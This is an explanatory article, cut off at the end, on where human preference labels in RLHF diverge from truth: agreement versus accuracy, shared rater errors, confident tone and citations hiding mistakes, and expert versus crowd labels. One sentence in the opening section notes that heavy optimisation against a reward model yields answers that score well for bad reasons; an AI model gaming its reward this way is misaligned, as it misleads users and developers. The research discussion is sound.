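# Where human preference labels stop tracking truth, and how to find those domains before training

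## What a preference label is and when it tracks truth

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements of their output. Developers use it mainly on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Usually, a person called a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and records which is better. That record is a preference label. A developer collects thousands of these labels and trains the model to write the kind of answer that raters tend to choose.

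RLHF suits goals that nobody can write down as a rule, such as a clear explanation or a kind tone. But many prompts ask for facts, and a rater can prefer a false answer. How often this happens depends on the subject and the rater. A developer who does not know where it happens will train the model on the mistaken labels too.

### From comparisons to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a procedure that became the template for later models. OpenAI first trained a language model to follow instructions using answers written by people. About 40 contractors then compared the model's answers. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine answers, which yields 6 to 36 pairs of a better and a worse answer.

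The second step trained a reward model on those pairs. This is a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score. Training adjusts it until its scores reproduce the raters' choices as closely as possible. In the last step, optimisation, the language model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the language model from moving too far from its starting point, because enough optimisation against the reward model produces answers that score well for bad reasons. This last step used 31,000 prompts, with the reward model's scores in place of rater labels.

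RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, alongside training on example answers and training on tasks where a program can verify the result, such as mathematics (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Preference labels therefore matter most where no program can check the answer. This includes poems and tone of voice, but also a good deal of history, law and nutrition, where answers are true or false and checking them requires someone who knows the subject.

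The link between labels and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that a rater prefers A. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%. Training uses the same formula to estimate the gap from raters' choices. If 73 of 100 raters chose A, the best-fitting gap is about 1.

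The fitted scores don't take into account which answer is true. When 90% of raters choose a false answer, the best-fitting scores put it 2.2 points ahead of the true one, and more labels only make that estimate more precise. When raters guess, the gap shrinks towards zero and the reward model learns nothing about which answer is right. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares using one scale for all prompts, whether easy or hard to evaluate, to using a single rating system for chess, Go and poker, and suggests that the model might also estimate how much judgements vary. That could help where raters are inconsistent, but it would do little where they make the same mistake, because their judgements then hardly vary.

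A rater who prefers a false answer has not always made a mistake. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown, all of which may be wrong. The label also depends on the rater's instructions. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness when they collected training labels, and asked raters to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation.

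### Agreement and accuracy

Label accuracy is how often the label favours the correct answer when one of the two answers is correct and the other is incorrect. Measuring it requires a reference answer established independently of the raters. Agreement is how often raters give the same label, and anyone with two labels per comparison can compute it. This is largely why developers report agreement much more often than accuracy. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. Several who had managed such projects said that high agreement does not imply correct labels, but they pursued it anyway because outsiders expect it.

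Raw agreement has a known flaw, which is that people sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, the commonest correction, compares the observed agreement Pₒ with the agreement Pₑ that chance would produce, given how often each rater uses each label:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If each rater picks the left-hand answer about half the time, they would agree about 50% of the time by chance, so kappa is about 0.45. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) covers related statistics for other designs, including Fleiss' kappa for larger groups of raters and Krippendorff's alpha for data with missing labels.

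The correction can give odd results when nearly all labels are the same. In a check of test materials for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark, one person accepted all 200 items and another accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of items, but kappa was exactly 0 because two people who accept almost everything would agree that often by chance. That value is correct in the sense that the two showed no ability to agree on which items were bad.

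However, no correction for chance agreement can show whether raters are right. If raters are each right 90% of the time, independently of one another, two of them will both be right 81% of the time and both be wrong 1% of the time, so they agree 82% of the time. If they are each right only 10% of the time, two of them will both be right 1% of the time and both be wrong 81% of the time, so they still agree 82% of the time. Kappa is 0.64 for both groups if raters choose each side of the screen equally often, so nobody could tell from the labels alone which group is well informed and which is misinformed.

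High and low agreement can each go with high and low label accuracy:

| | High label accuracy | Low label accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| High agreement | "What is the capital of France?" Almost everyone rejects Lyon. | "Why is summer warmer than winter?" Raters who believe that the Earth is nearer the Sun in summer all choose that answer. |
| Low agreement | "How do I boil an egg?" Raters reject a wrong method but split between two good ones. | "Can I set my home office against tax?" Most raters guess. |

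The question about summer is an example of a shared error, a wrong judgement that most raters in a group make. (The cause is the tilt of the Earth's axis. The Earth is farthest from the Sun in early July, during the northern summer.)

Preference labels can be accurate even when raters often disagree. When one answer is right and the other wrong, raters who are mostly right must mostly agree, but the agreement rate covers all comparisons, including those between two correct answers. Suppose both answers are correct in eight pairs out of ten and raters split evenly on style, while in the other two pairs 95% of labels favour the correct answer. Label accuracy on the pairs with a wrong answer is then 95%, but overall agreement is about 58%. A developer who discarded this domain for its low agreement would lose good labels.

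### Why more raters do not cure a shared error

Collecting several labels for each comparison and keeping the majority's choice can reduce errors from unreliable labels. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that this depends on how accurate the individual voters are. If each voter is independently right more than half the time, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as voters are added, but if each is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

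With three raters who are each right 40% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.4³ = 0.064, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.288. So the majority is right about 35% of the time, less often than one rater alone.

| Number of raters | Majority right, if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right, if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
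| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Even the encouraging column assumes that raters judge independently, an assumption that *Jury Theorems* calls highly problematic even when voters never communicate. Two strangers may have read the same textbook or fallen for the same confident phrase. Average accuracy also hides differences between questions. In a hypothetical dataset, raters are right 90% of the time on seven questions in ten and, because of common misconceptions, 20% of the time on the other three, for an average of 69%. If raters were 69% accurate on every question, a majority of eleven would be right 91% of the time. Here it is right only about 70% of the time, because the majority is almost always right on the seven questions and almost always wrong on the other three.

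Real labels show a milder version of the same shortfall. In OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a single rater matched the researchers' choice 72% of the time, and the most common label among three raters matched it 77% of the time. If raters had disagreed with the researchers independently and at the same rate on every pair, the three-rater figure should have been 81%. The researchers' choices were also judgements, so the gap doesn't measure error, but it suggests that raters tended to disagree with the researchers on the same pairs.

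Averaging ratings does not simply cancel out rater inconsistency either. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, studied a dataset in which people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower than the others. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts, though the study leaves open whether the new verdicts were better.

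### Three reasons why labels leave the truth

Sometimes the rater cannot check the answer. Two summaries of a tenancy law may both read well, and a rater without legal training or the time to look up the statute can judge them only by how they read. Some raters will guess, which pushes label accuracy towards 50%. Others will rely on length or a confident tone, and if most of them rely on the same cue, agreement can be high even though nobody has checked the answer. More time, access to sources, or raters trained in the subject may help.

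A rater may instead hold a false belief. Someone who is sure that the Earth is nearer the Sun in summer feels no need to look it up, so a longer time limit changes little. People in the same nation, political party or profession often share such beliefs, and a rater pool (the group from whom a developer collects labels) drawn from one such group will reproduce them. Likewise, James warns that experts with similar backgrounds may agree closely while amplifying a bias they share. An expert's label is usually better evidence about the truth than a layperson's, but it can still be wrong.

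Some questions have no agreed correct answer. Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and set the results side by side. Lambert contrasts choosing the better poem with answering a question such as who is president of the United States. Lambert's *Lecture 8* describes preferences as "what we reach for when there is no right answer". Label accuracy is undefined for the goldfish poems, so it should not be reported as low. It is also undefined for whether a city should spend more on parks or on policing, although an answer to that question may include claims about crime rates that are true or false, and a developer can check those separately.

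Questions of this kind need another standard. One requirement is that the label reflect a preference at all. Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a routine greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They propose checking whether a rater's judgement stays the same under repetition, rewording and a change of order. A judgement that passes is stable, but it still matters whose it is. Ouyang and colleagues say their procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers, and not to human values in general.

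Harvey and colleagues instead sort labelling problems into five sources: raters who ignore instructions, ambiguous instructions, material that lacks the necessary information, judgements that depend on personal values or beliefs, and raters from the wrong population. Their scheme is useful for repairing a labelling project, but less so for deciding whether labels track truth, because it puts false beliefs and differing values in the same category, "subjectivity". A reference answer can expose a false belief but is irrelevant to a difference in values.

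### What to map, and when

A domain is a set of questions alike both in subject and in what it takes to check an answer. Subject alone is too coarse. Within history, almost anyone can check the year a war ended, but a four-paragraph account of its causes may contain an error that only a specialist would see. The description of a domain should also include the rater pool, because physicists and passers-by would label the question about summer differently. It should include the time allowed as well, since James cites evidence that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgements and may raise agreement for the wrong reasons. In the summarisation project, agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. A figure for label accuracy therefore applies to a particular combination of subject, type of answer,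 rater pool and time limit, and may not hold when any of them changes.

Developers need such a map before training, partly because the usual tests afterwards cannot reveal the problem. They test a reward model on labels held out from its training. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues predicted 72.4% of the choices of raters whose labels they had been trained on and 69.6% of the choices of other raters. This is a fair test of whether a model predicts raters' choices, but a model that had learned an error the raters share would pass it easily. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an earlier OpenAI paper, made the same point about evaluating a finished model with the people who had supplied its labels. It said that success shows a good fit to their judgements but leaves open whether those judgements capture what matters. Optimisation can also enlarge an error that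 was small in the labels.

A developer can act on the map before training, for instance by sending a domain to experts, allowing more time or replacing the labels with reference answers. Lambert describes a typical contract for preference data as six weeks of weekly batches, the first of them for calibration, so the developer can make changes while the labels are still coming in. Discarding suspect labels is a cruder option. In the summarisation project, excluding raters with poor agreement did not improve the reward model, and keeping even low-confidence labels worked better than dropping them, though the model was judged by how well it predicted other labels. Harvey and colleagues observe that nobody would need raters if the truth were available for every item. Developers cannot check every label, so the map has to be built from signals in the labels themselves and from samples that experts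 have checked.

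## Confident wording and missed factual errors

Raters who cannot check an answer may judge it by how it sounds. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested this by having some people score answers for quality while others looked for errors. The models included Falcon 40B and Llama 2 13B, which are far weaker than current ones, so the error rates below do not describe today's chatbots. Its findings about raters are more likely to still apply, and later work on newer models has found related effects.

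### What a quality score leaves out

The first experiment used 900 texts, some by models and some by people, that summarised a news article, described a product or explained how to do something. The raters were crowd workers, hired online without a check of their knowledge of the subject. One group scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Another group marked which of ten errors each text contained: harmful content, bad grammar, acting beyond a chatbot's role, repetition, refusal of a reasonable request, wrong formatting, irrelevance, factual error, misrepresentation of the request (which the study calls inconsistency) and self-contradiction.

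A Lasso regression then estimated how much each error lowered the score. It predicts the score of an answer as

score = b − w₁x₁ − w₂x₂ − … − w₁₀x₁₀

Here each x is 1 if raters marked that error and 0 if not, b is the predicted score of an answer without errors, and each w is the number of points the error takes off the score. An ordinary regression chooses the weights that bring the predictions closest to the real scores. Lasso adds a penalty for the total size of the weights, so an error keeps a weight above zero only if including it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

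Six of the ten error types kept a nonzero weight in the Lasso regression. Refusal had the largest weight, while factual error and inconsistency had much smaller ones. The Lasso penalty shrinks the weights of rare errors more, and the errors with no weight were the rarest, so the result doesn't show that raters tolerate harmful answers. But rarity can't explain the low weight of factual errors, because raters marked them in about 6% of texts and refusals in only about 2%.

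The low weight could mean that scorers noticed false claims and cared little, but it is at least as plausible that they never noticed them. Scorers rated how happy they would be with the answer, and only the error-marking group was told to look facts up. The error marks were also noisy, which pulls the weight towards zero. Agreement was 0.94 for refusal, which anyone can see, and 0.64 for factual error, which takes a search to find. Both figures are Gwet's AC1, a relative of kappa that behaves better when nearly all labels are the same.

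Raters' general impressions of an answer also affected how many factual errors they marked. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant. They also marked more factual errors in them, even though the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request.

### Errors in assertive answers

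The second experiment varied the tone. Hidden instructions told the models to respond authoritatively, cautiously, in simple words or in complex language, and a fifth set of answers had no such instruction. Raters saw only the answers, 1,500 in all. Because an instruction about tone might also change how often a model is wrong, the three researchers checked 300 answers for each error type themselves and used their own verdicts as the reference. With refusals left out, the shares of answers with a factual error were:

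| Hidden instruction | Marked by crowd workers | Marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowd workers marked about a fifth as many factual errors as the researchers did in ordinary answers, less than a tenth as many in authoritative answers, and more than half as many in cautious ones. They rated the cautious answers the most error-prone of the five sets, while the researchers rated them the least error-prone. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, which left fewer claims to get wrong. Assertiveness is still a confounder, because it changes how many errors raters report separately from how many there are.

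Haste probably contributed to the gap. Crowd workers earned £0.60 for marking the errors in a pair of answers, at a median rate of over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair. Majority voting may have widened the gap too. In the first experiment, which had a similar set-up, four people marked each answer and the most common verdict counted, so an error that only one of them spotted would not be recorded.

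The weak point of this experiment is its reference, the researchers' own ratings. The researchers put "expert" in quotation marks and concede that these ratings are not strictly unbiased. They had proposed the hypothesis, they could see the tone of the answers they were checking, and they were not specialists in the topics. Someone who expects assertive answers to hide errors may check those answers more closely. The sample was also small. If the 300 answers were spread evenly, each of the researchers' percentages comes from about 60 answers, and the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is two or three answers. The table is good evidence that crowd workers missed many errors, but weaker evidence of how much tone contributed.

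Ratings of assertiveness also correlated with ratings of overall quality, at 0.68 compared with 0.53 for complexity. The researchers say the cause could run either way, since good answers may simply sound more confident. Answers from models told to be cautious received the lowest quality scores, but that instruction also raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%, which may partly explain the low scores.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, avoided the problem with the reference by planting the errors themselves. Each of 800 crowd workers read one AI explanation of a moral judgement about an illustrated scenario. Some explanations left out a step, contradicted themselves or invented a detail. The researchers also varied the tone by swapping phrases such as "perhaps" and "without doubt". Confident wording cut the odds that a reader reported an error by about 39% compared with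 neutral wording. That estimate includes explanations with no planted error, so some of the drop may be fewer false alarms. Agreement with the verdict and trust in the system barely changed, so the experiment supports the claim that a confident tone hides errors but not that it wins approval.

Preference data suggest that raters punish doubt more than they reward emphasis. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) counted expressions of certainty and uncertainty in four datasets used to train a reward model. Hedges were more common in the rejected texts (5.02%) than in the chosen ones (4.47%), but expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). In a separate trivia task, people relied on a plain "The answer is…" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on an emphatic answer. A developer who searched a dataset for words like "definitely" would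 therefore miss many false statements that sound confident without them.

### Citations and charts

Citations offer another way to look reliable. The standard method for studying such features comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. LMSYS (2024), the group behind the site, wanted to separate style from substance in the votes, and added features such as length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry model:

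log-odds that A wins = r(A) − r(B) + β × (difference in the feature)

If β is positive, answers with more of the feature win more often than the strength of the two models would predict.

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied this to 12,652 votes on models that search the web. Users tended to prefer longer answers (β = 0.334) and answers with more citations (β = 0.209). The citation coefficient implies that an answer one unit ahead on the study's normalised scale, and otherwise equal, would win about 55% of the time. For about 800 conversations, a language model judged whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Users seem to have rewarded citations without opening them, although the analysis is correlational and heavily cited answers may be better in other ways.

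Miroyan and colleagues had three experts judge 100 samples to check that users weren't voting at random. Excluding ties, experts and users agreed 68% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance (kappa = 0.36). This rules out random voting but doesn't measure label accuracy, because the experts had no reference answers and only the user knew what the prompt was for.

Other rater pools treat citations differently. In *SciArena* (2025), where researchers vote on answers about scientific literature, voters favoured citations that supported the claim, and the number of citations was not a dominant factor. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of those comparisons, adjusting for length and content. One standard deviation more citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while the same increase in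 the variety of sources raised it by 1.8. The two sites differ in their questions and answer formats as well as their voters, so the voters' expertise may not explain the difference. Still, a developer has to measure a style effect again before applying it to another rater pool.

In data analysis, voters similarly favor reports with more charts and tables. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,038 votes from 779 users who submitted their own data and compared two complete reports by AI agents. Among users who gave reasons, 60.9% chose "More complete" and 48.5% "More accurate". With the competing models and eight other features held fixed, a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of figures multiplied a report's odds of winning by 1.68, and the same increase in tables by 1.58. Longer running time also raised the odds by a factor of 1.59, but extra words had no clear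 effect.

Figures can convey substance, so preferring a report for its figures is not necessarily a mistake. The more worrying result comes from 37 comparisons in which three AI judges agreed that one report had the better figures and the other was more correct. Users picked the more correct report in 15 of these (40.5%), while the judges picked it 68% to 78% of the time. In one survival analysis, the user preferred the report with stronger charts, but all three judges chose the other, two of them because it distinguished a non-significant result from evidence that two groups are the same. However, the users' result is statistically compatible with choosing at random, and the judges had an advantage because they also decided which report was more correct.

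### Risky answers as well as risky subjects

These effects appear across subjects, in how-to guides, web searches and statistical reports, and a confident tone in medical advice raises the same concern. A map that listed only topics would miss them, so it should also mark risky types of answer, such as unhedged explanations, pages of citations that nobody opens and reports full of charts, particularly where checking is slow.

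Style can also make labels look better informed than they are, because confident wording is often a useful clue to correctness. *Relying on the Unreliable* tested models from 2023 on four-option exam questions and found that 53% of answers with expressions of certainty were correct, compared with 32% of answers with hedges. Suppose a rater who knows nothing about the subject compares one answer of each kind and always picks the confident one. If the two answers are right or wrong independently, the probability that only the confident answer is right is 0.53 × 0.68 = 0.36, and the probability that only the hedged answer is right is 0.47 × 0.32 = 0.15. Among pairs with exactly one correct answer, the rater would therefore pick it 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.15), or about 71%, of the time.

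That 71% is an average of 100% accuracy on pairs where the confident answer is right and 0% on pairs where the hedged answer is right. A developer can find this pattern by splitting expert-checked comparisons into these two groups and calculating label accuracy for each. A large gap suggests that raters are following the style. The same test works for length, citations or charts, and developers can find other features to test by using methods that extract rewarded features from the labels.

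One reply is that preference votes were never meant to measure correctness. Miroyan and colleagues say they do not treat the preferred answer as the correct one. Arena (2026), the company that now runs the voting site, introduced a ranking in July that combines votes with factual accuracy, and argued that rewarding style is not a mistake because good communication is part of a good answer. Arena had used search agents to check over two million claims from real conversations, and found that models' accuracy scores were only weakly correlated with their user preference scores.

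Whether a preference label can be wrong depends on what it is for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters: they can extend the designers' own judgements to new cases, provide evidence about some fact, or decide with authority as representatives of the public. A representative group that is asked which tone it prefers cannot be wrong in the way that raters giving evidence about a fact can. But many training labels are collected for a different purpose. OpenAI, for example, told InstructGPT raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" (quoted in Coyne, 2026). When truth is part of the task, a vote for a confident falsehood is an error, whatever else the rater liked about the answer.

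The reply also applies only to the first of Hosking and colleagues' experiments, in which nobody asked the scorers about truth. In the second, raters were asked directly about factual errors and told to use Wikipedia or Google, yet they still reported far fewer errors than the researchers found. Coyne recommends collecting separate labels for separate qualities. That would prevent a pleasant tone from making up for inaccuracy in a single score, but raters would still need the time and knowledge to check accuracy.

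## Experts and crowd workers judging the same answers

Crowd workers often lack the knowledge to check an answer. Developers can hire experts who have it, but experts cost more and work more slowly. To decide where to use them, a developer needs to know how often their labels would differ from a crowd's. The best way to find out is to have both groups judge the same answers. Few studies do this, and an early study of experts' judgements did not.

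### What experts look for

Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired experts in seven fields, each with at least a bachelor's degree and work experience in their field. The experts compared pairs of answers to questions from two Reddit forums where people ask for explanations. Each pair contained a popular forum reply and either a less popular reply or an answer by GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT. In each comparison, an expert chose the better answer and wrote a paragraph explaining the choice. The experts made 260 judgements of 140 pairs.

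Xu and colleagues then compared 50 of the experts' explanations with 50 that crowd workers had written for WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that answered questions using web pages. Experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and crowd workers 20 times. Completeness decided the choice 12 times for experts and 6 times for crowd workers. Crowd workers more often chose an answer for being concise or specific, which takes no special knowledge to judge. In both groups, the most common deciding factor was how easy the answer was to follow.

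One question was whether the body absorbs all blood clots. According to one answer, blood thinners break clots down, but the expert pointed out that they do not. A reader without medical training could easily miss this error, since breaking down clots sounds like something a blood thinner should do.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups judged different questions, which seriously weakens the comparison. The groups also judged different models. Experts had to explain every choice, while crowd workers could skip the explanation. The experts wrote about three times as much, so they had more room to mention accuracy or anything else. They reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on each question, and crowd workers might also have caught more errors with that much time. With only 50 explanations per group, the difference between 12 and 6 could easily be chance, but the difference between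 36 and 20 probably isn't.

The experts often disagreed with each other. Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) later repeated the exercise in the same seven fields with answers by GPT-4, a stronger model, and three experts per field. Both studies corrected their agreement figures for chance:

| Field | Agreement in Xu and colleagues (number of experts) | Agreement in Sachdeva and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
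| History | 0.65 (3) | 0.52 |
| Biology | 0.52 (3) | 0.36 |
| Physics | 0.50 (2) | 0.01 |
| Economics | 0.40 (2) | 0.31 |
| Law | one expert only | 0.59 |
| Technology | one expert only | 0.53 |
| Chemistry | one expert only | 0.20 |

The figures in this table depend on small samples and on which answers were compared, so they don't reliably rank fields by how settled their facts are. The first column rests on two or three people, and the second on about 15% of the questions, or roughly 15 per field. Experts in the first study agreed more when both answers came from people, a type of pair that the second study did not include. History experts chose GPT-3's answer 24% of the time and GPT-4's 91% of the time. A developer therefore can't use a table like this to tell how reliable a physicist's label will be.

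### Two pools, one set of comparisons

The public dataset MultiPref allows a fairer test. It contains 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models, and two crowd workers and two experts labelled each one. The experts had graduate degrees in the relevant subject, according to *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025). *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that all the raters came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for online tasks, so the main known difference between the two groups was education.

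*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used MultiPref to measure how much the labels change depending on whether the rater pool is experts or crowd workers. Raters marked answer A as better, answer B as better or the two as tied. MultiPref's creators had assumed that raters within a pool do not vary, but Jha found that the two experts on a comparison disagreed 50.1% of the time. If experts used the three labels in the same proportions as all the raters together, that is a kappa of only about 0.2.

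The two experts disagreed on about half the dataset, which leaves no majority, so the expert label for those comparisons depends on an arbitrary tie-breaking rule. Jha therefore used only the 2,885 comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers also agreed with each other. The two pools gave different labels on 23.6% of these comparisons and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. In the remaining differences, one pool chose a winner and the other chose a tie.

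Applying a tie rule to all 10,461 comparisons gives very different figures:

| Treatment of pools that disagree internally | Pools' labels differ | Pools choose opposite winners |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out (2,885 comparisons remain) | 23.6% | 9.2% |
| Count every split as a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% |
| Prefer B, then a tie, then A | 36.6% | 9.4% |
| Prefer A, then a tie, then B | 49.8% | 16.8% |
| Prefer A, then B, then a tie | 44.9% | 29.8% |

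Under the last rule, a reversal can be an artefact of how ties are broken. Suppose both crowd workers choose B, while one expert chooses A and the other B. The rule treats the experts' split as an A, so the comparison counts as a reversal even though three of the four raters chose B. Since raters in this dataset chose B almost twice as often as A, rules that favour A produce many such cases.

Counting every split as a tie has the opposite effect, because a reversal then requires two experts to agree on one answer and two crowd workers to agree on the other. These comparisons are the ones behind the 9.2% figure, about 265 out of 2,885. They make up 2.5% of 10,461.

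Jha argues that 9.2% is a floor because raters agree with each other mostly on easier comparisons. But some reversals would occur even if the two pools contained the same kind of people. Suppose there are two pairs of raters, and each rater independently chooses A 80% of the time, with no ties. Each pair agrees with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so both pairs are unanimous 0.68² = 46% of the time. They are unanimous in opposite directions 2 × 0.8² × 0.2² = 5% of the time. The reversal rate among comparisons with two unanimous pairs is therefore 11%, even though the raters don't differ in expertise.

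Jha found almost the same reversal rate in a second dataset, MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots. Its creators and a group of recruited experts had judged some of the same answers. In the 246 cases where each group was unanimous, the two groups chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time. Neither group consisted of crowd workers, so MultiPref's 9.2% measures how often a developer would get the opposite label by hiring the other pool, not how often expertise made the difference. Isolating the effect of expertise would require checking whether crowd workers disagree with experts more often than with each other. MultiPref contains the labels for this, but Jha does not report the comparison.

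A developer also could not have found the disputed labels by looking for evenly matched models. Jha divided the comparisons into three groups by how far apart the two models were in overall quality. With a tie rule applied, the pools' labels differed on 48.1% of comparisons in the closest group, 50.3% in the middle group and 51.4% in the group with the widest gap.

Few other datasets permit this kind of analysis. Jha tried two more, PRISM and HelpSteer2. PRISM has only one rater per conversation, and HelpSteer2 has combined scores with no record of who gave them. A developer who may want to compare rater pools later has to collect labels from each pool on the same answers and store each rater's label separately.

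### Why the ranking of models did not move

Despite these differences, experts and crowd workers ranked the six models in MultiPref in the same order. Jha scored each model by its average result over all its comparisons, and most disagreements cancelled out because the crowd sometimes favoured a given model and sometimes its opponent. Switching from expert to crowd labels changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points.

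Two neighbouring models change places only if one moves relative to the other by more than the gap between them. Jha estimated that these relative movements have a standard deviation of 2.6 points. If they follow a bell curve, then

P(two neighbours swap) = Φ(−gap / 2.6)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Two of the models were only 0.8 points apart, which gives a 38% chance of a swap. They happened not to swap.

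By the same formula, a swap becomes more likely when more models fall within the same range. If six models are spread evenly over the range that Jha observed, neighbours are 4.0 points apart and each of the five neighbouring pairs has about a 6% chance of swapping, so the chance of at least one swap is about 0.28. With ten models, the gap shrinks to 2.2 points, each of the nine pairs has about a 20% chance, and the chance of at least one swap rises to 1 − 0.8⁹, or about 0.86.

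These numbers are less solid than they look. To support them, Jha drew repeated random samples from the real comparisons and found that the ranking changed in 28% of them, which matches the formula's 0.28. But the formula assumed equal gaps, and the real gaps were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. With those gaps the formula gives about 0.6, so the match appears to be a coincidence. Even so, the more models share a range, the closer together they are, and the less it takes to reorder them. Public rankings often include many more than six models, and *SciArena* covers 47.

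A stable ranking is weak evidence of reliable labels, because a ranking averages over thousands of comparisons, while a reward model is trained on individual ones. Jha suspects that reward models inherit the differences between annotator pools but did not train one to test this.

### AI judges and crowd labels

Many developers now save money by having a language model choose the better answer. They usually justify this by reporting how often such an AI judge agrees with people, which raises the question of which people. Jha gave three openly available models a sample of 2,500 MultiPref comparisons each:

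| AI judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowd workers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 points |
| Gemma 4 26B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 points |

All three judges agreed more with the crowd than with the experts. However, the table leaves out comparisons on which a judge changed its verdict when Jha swapped the order of the answers. The first judge did so on 44.6% of comparisons and the other two on about 24%. The main measure, which Jha chose in advance, includes all comparisons, and on it the differences shrink to 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points. Two of the three are then small enough to be compatible with no lean. Changing only a judge's reply format had a much larger effect. The same model gave the same verdict in both formats on just 47.2% of comparisons.

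The cause of the lean is unknown. Jha first attributed it to random noise in the labels, but then more consistent judges should have had a larger lean, and the most consistent judge had the smallest. The judges may instead reproduce crowd workers' preferences because their developers trained them on those preferences. Jha could not test this without knowing what data the developers had used.

A study with practising specialists found a larger gap. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, wrote 25 prompts on diet and 25 on mental health, and had two OpenAI models answer each. Ten registered dietitians or ten clinical psychologists chose the better answer, as did ten lay people per field and an AI judge, GPT-4. Agreement with the judge was as follows:

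| | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists, ordinary judge | 64% | 60% |
| Specialists, judge told to act as an expert | 68% | 64% |
| Lay people, ordinary judge | 80% | 80% |
| Lay people, judge told to act as an expert | 76% | 76% |

The specialists agreed with each other only 75% of the time in dietetics and 72% in mental health, so no judge could have matched them all, and the figures of 64% and 68% are less poor than they look next to 100%. The samples are also tiny. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of 4, which would be the case if each group had one combined verdict on each of the 25 prompts. If so, telling the judge to act as an expert changed the outcome on one prompt per field, and the ordinary judge's agreement with lay people differed from its agreement with specialists by four or five prompts.

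The specialists' explanations make the gap more convincing. The specialists objected to statements that GPT-4, the judge, had passed over, such as an answer that suggested a diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms. They also disagreed with GPT-4 about what makes an answer clear. GPT-4 tended to favour detail, while specialists often wanted something short that a client could absorb. Xu and colleagues found almost the reverse, with crowd workers valuing brevity and experts valuing completeness. Experts' preferences seem to depend on whom they think the answer is for.

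AI judges do not always side with the crowd. When raters have specific criteria to apply, the judges often come closer to experts than crowd workers do:

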